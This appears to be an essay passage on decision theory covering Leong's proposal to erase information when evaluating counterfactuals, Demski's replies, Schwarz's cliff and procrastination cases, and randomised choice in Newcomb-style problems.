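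The comparison needs a small correction. An agent who would take one box if it were empty, but both if it were full, does take one box and gets nothing. An agent gets the million by being disposed to take one box *on seeing the million*. Leong later allowed for this, and came to think that "erasing" was a misleading word here. In his revised description, we relax the assumption that the agent actually sees a full box, and allow that the predictor may only have considered how she would respond to one.

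The two cases have different consequences for CDT. Erasing the agent's habit of maximising leaves the bills unchanged, so the consistent alternatives pay $5 and $10, as the interventions do. Erasing the agent's choice between the boxes lets their contents vary, and an agent who would take both finds $1,000, whereas the intervention gives $1,001,000. A causalist will reply that the agent can see the million and has no reason to pretend it isn't there. As Demski observed in the discussion below Leong's post, academic decision theorists tend to judge a theory by its advice to someone already in the situation, even if nobody who followed that advice could end up in it.

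We can also erase too much information about how the agent decides. Suppose that an agent who takes one transparent box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while one who takes both will choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how she decides, agents who take one box end up with different amounts, so one-boxing has no single value. Leong instead compares policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that begins with one box yields $1,002,000 and the best that begins with both yields $10,001,000, so here she should take both.

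A program can get much of the benefit without forgetting anything. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) adds a rule called "playing chicken with the universe", under which the program immediately takes any option it can prove it will not take. If its proof system proves only truths, it will never find such a proof. It therefore can't find a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. Since it can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10, it could combine the two proofs to infer that it does not take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. Leong regards rules like this as tricks for acting as though we had forgotten. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of programs that know their own search order, only this strategy guarantees the best choice, but finds it unsatisfying for a program to sabotage its self-knowledge.

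### Demski and Leong on who has to forget

Demski denied that a decision becomes trivial once the agent can infer what she will do. He imagined a perfect predictor that cooks you a dinner it predicts you will eat. If it served you food you dislike, you could infer that you were going to eat it. You should still be disposed to refuse such food, because that disposition prevents the predictor from serving it.

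Leong thought an agent can make a situation impossible only figuratively, because any situation an agent is in must be possible. He preferred to talk about how an agent responds to inputs. Demski meant literally that an agent can make a situation impossible. A program that plays chicken would take an option if it proved that it wouldn't, so it never reaches such a proof. Demski also doubted that talking about inputs covers every case, since an agent may learn what it will do from its own reasoning.

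Leong's main argument for erasure was that, without it, nothing determines which impossible acts to consider. Given a complete description of a world and an agent, only one act is possible, and there are countless others that the agent does not perform. Demski answered that the agent's procedure already determines which acts to consider, because it evaluates each output on a given list. A robot, for example, has a definite set of possible movements even if it can reliably predict which one it will make. He thought the hard part was working out the *consequences* of an option the agent knows it will reject. Leong replied that an outside judge may fault an agent for failing to consider an option, so the agent's own list can't be the standard. Some procedures also take shortcuts and never evaluate their options one by one.

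Demski's second objection was that erasing has too many free parameters to explain much. Leong had claimed that a rule for what to erase would solve the problem of counterfactuals "for free". Demski compared this to saying that a theory of counterfactuals would solve decision theory for free.

In the two-bills case, the answer depends on the rule for which facts to erase. If we keep the fact that the agent maximises and instead erase what the bills are worth, there is a consistent world in which the agent takes the $5 because the $10 bill is counterfeit, and taking the $5 is the better choice there. Leong could exclude this world by allowing us to erase only information about the agent. But he has to erase the fact that the transparent box contains a million, which is not information about the agent in any ordinary sense. If he keeps the bills' values fixed because the agent's choice does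 not affect them, he is using CDT's rule again.

Leong conceded that "for free" was a slight exaggeration, but said that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters and that his proposal was at a very early stage. When a commenter asked whether anyone could choose what to erase except by hand, he said he would be pleased even with a method that relied on choosing by hand. If it covered most cases, it would at least reveal the assumptions behind people's intuitions and give critics something to criticize.

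Finally, Demski objected that erasure seemed to be something only theorists would do, never the agent. He thinks of a decision problem as a world with a hole in it. The theorist chooses a program to fill the hole, but that program then has to reason well in a world with no hole. Leong largely accepted this account of his own aim. He wanted to get from a complete description of a world to a decision problem as an outsider would see it, while Demski wanted to get from the outsider's problem to the one the agent faces. Leong feared that skipping the first step would lead them to build in assumptions about it without noticing.

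In the end, they treated this as a disagreement about what to investigate first. Demski still suspected that the outside view would introduce assumptions that theorists would later have to drop, because they too are parts of the world and never have a complete description of it. An outside view may be enough to judge whether CDT gives good advice in general, but it is less help to a driver who must use everything she knows to decide whether to trust an intervention this morning.

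### Why would you take it?

If we erase the knowledge that an agent maximises, we also leave unspecified why it would take the $5. Schwarz (2019), who accepts CDT, raises this question in *Why would you do that?* as a worry about how to formulate the theory. Suppose you will choose B because you have every reason to. If you chose A instead, would you do so against your reasons, through some glitch in your brain, or would you have different beliefs and desires?

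Schwarz finds a problem either way. Suppose you are afraid of heights and sensibly stay away from the edge of a cliff. If going there would mean that you weren't afraid, going may look better than staying. To use invented values, suppose the view is worth 3 to you, fear is worth −10, and bewilderment at your own behaviour is worth another −5.

| What we imagine | Value |
|---|---|
| You stay away | 0 |
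| You go, and are not afraid | 3 |
| You go, and are afraid | −7 |
| You go through a glitch, afraid and bewildered | −12 |

The second row wrongly implies that the agent should go. A similar problem arises for Professor Procrastinate, who knows that he would never finish a review if he agreed to write it. If his accepting would have to make sense given his beliefs and desires, then perhaps he would have a stronger sense of duty and would finish, which wrongly implies that he should accept. Schwarz adds that on this approach every choice would maximise expected utility if you made it, yet people can surely sometimes choose badly.

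The last row keeps your motives fixed. You would then probably turn back at once and seek medical advice, but Schwarz does not think we are asking about that when we ask how good it would be to go. Giving each possibility some probability only combines their faults.

A commenter, Dmitri, suggested the third row. When we suppose that he had worn a pink shirt today, we assume that shirts keep their colours, so we imagine that he put on a pink one in the morning, not that his shirt changed colour during the day. In the same way, we could assume that your beliefs and desires do not change while you deliberate, and that you act for a reason that continues to motivate you, though not necessarily your strongest. Schwarz remained uneasy about cases where you have no reason at all to go, because you could not explain why you were walking to the edge.

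Leong's second premise helps with some of this by allowing the causes of a choice to differ as long as nothing else that matters does. Your fear matters, so we may not remove it, but we could imagine that you are just as afraid and a little more curious about the view. The driver's reasons for turning left can vary more freely, because her journey time does not depend on them. However, if you care about your own motives, or if no small change in them would lead you to the cliff, there may be no suitable alternative. An intervention still gives a number in that case. Taken literally, it changes your action but not your motives, so a model that includes your reaction to acting against them will also predict your bewilderment.

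### Leaving it to chance

An agent could avoid being certain of its choice by occasionally choosing at random. If a program takes the $5 on one occasion in a hundred, P(takes the $5) is no longer zero, and the program can learn from experience that taking the $5 bill yields $5. It loses an average of five cents per choice by doing this, but choosing at random would be more dangerous if one of the options were a step towards a cliff.

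If the random draw affects only the choice, it is also the kind of background term that the proof of exact agreement requires. An agent that randomises this way has, built into how it works, the consistent alternatives that Leong needs.

But the agent must be unable to predict when it will choose at random. If it can tell that a choice will not be random, taking the other option again contradicts what it knows, and it may treat what it learned from its random choices as irrelevant. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random choice as the counterpart of playing chicken for agents that reason with probabilities.

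Uncertainty from other sources may not help. In an example Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Both paths are possible, but the agent expects disaster on the right because it would have to be insane to go there. Always going left for that reason is a mistake. The cosmic ray affects more than the choice, just as the accident both made the driver turn left and slowed her down.

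Even a well-designed random choice may mislead when others respond to what the agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard applying for a job with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A theft that results from a rare random choice may be impossible to foresee, and the interviewer may not hold it against the guard. The guard would then learn that stealing is profitable, even though someone who steals routinely would not get the job.

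The same thing can happen in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose an agent faces it every day, and the predictor foresees her usual choice but not her random exceptions. At first she usually takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. When she randomly takes both boxes instead, she gets $1,001,000, so she makes taking both her usual choice. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty. She gets $1,000 on most days and nothing when she randomly takes only the opaque box, so she keeps the new habit.

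A causalist would say that she has learned the truth, since taking both boxes was worth $1,000 more every day. To Leong, her experiments show only what happens when she departs from her usual choice, and he wants to know what would happen if her usual choice were different. Choosing at random ensures that she learns about departures from her usual choice. The private slip did much the same in the model where it explained the predictor's errors.

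Copies raise a similar problem. In the discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader proposed that a program should reason as if every agent had a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. The reply was that this would work only if the copies' random choices were correlated, which is not realistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. If each copy randomises separately, then when one cooperates at random, the other will usually still do whatever it normally does.

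Errors by the predictor can also make the missing option possible. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong supposes that the motorist draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it is 1, gives the hitchhiker a lift regardless of the prediction. A hitchhiker who never pays could then be in town, so we can ask what he would do there even if the motorist drew another number, such as 120. But Leong notes that people may reasonably want to treat a nearly perfect predictor differently from a perfect one. A hitchhiker who knows about the draw knows that he could get a lift and still refuse to pay, which a perfect predictor rules out.
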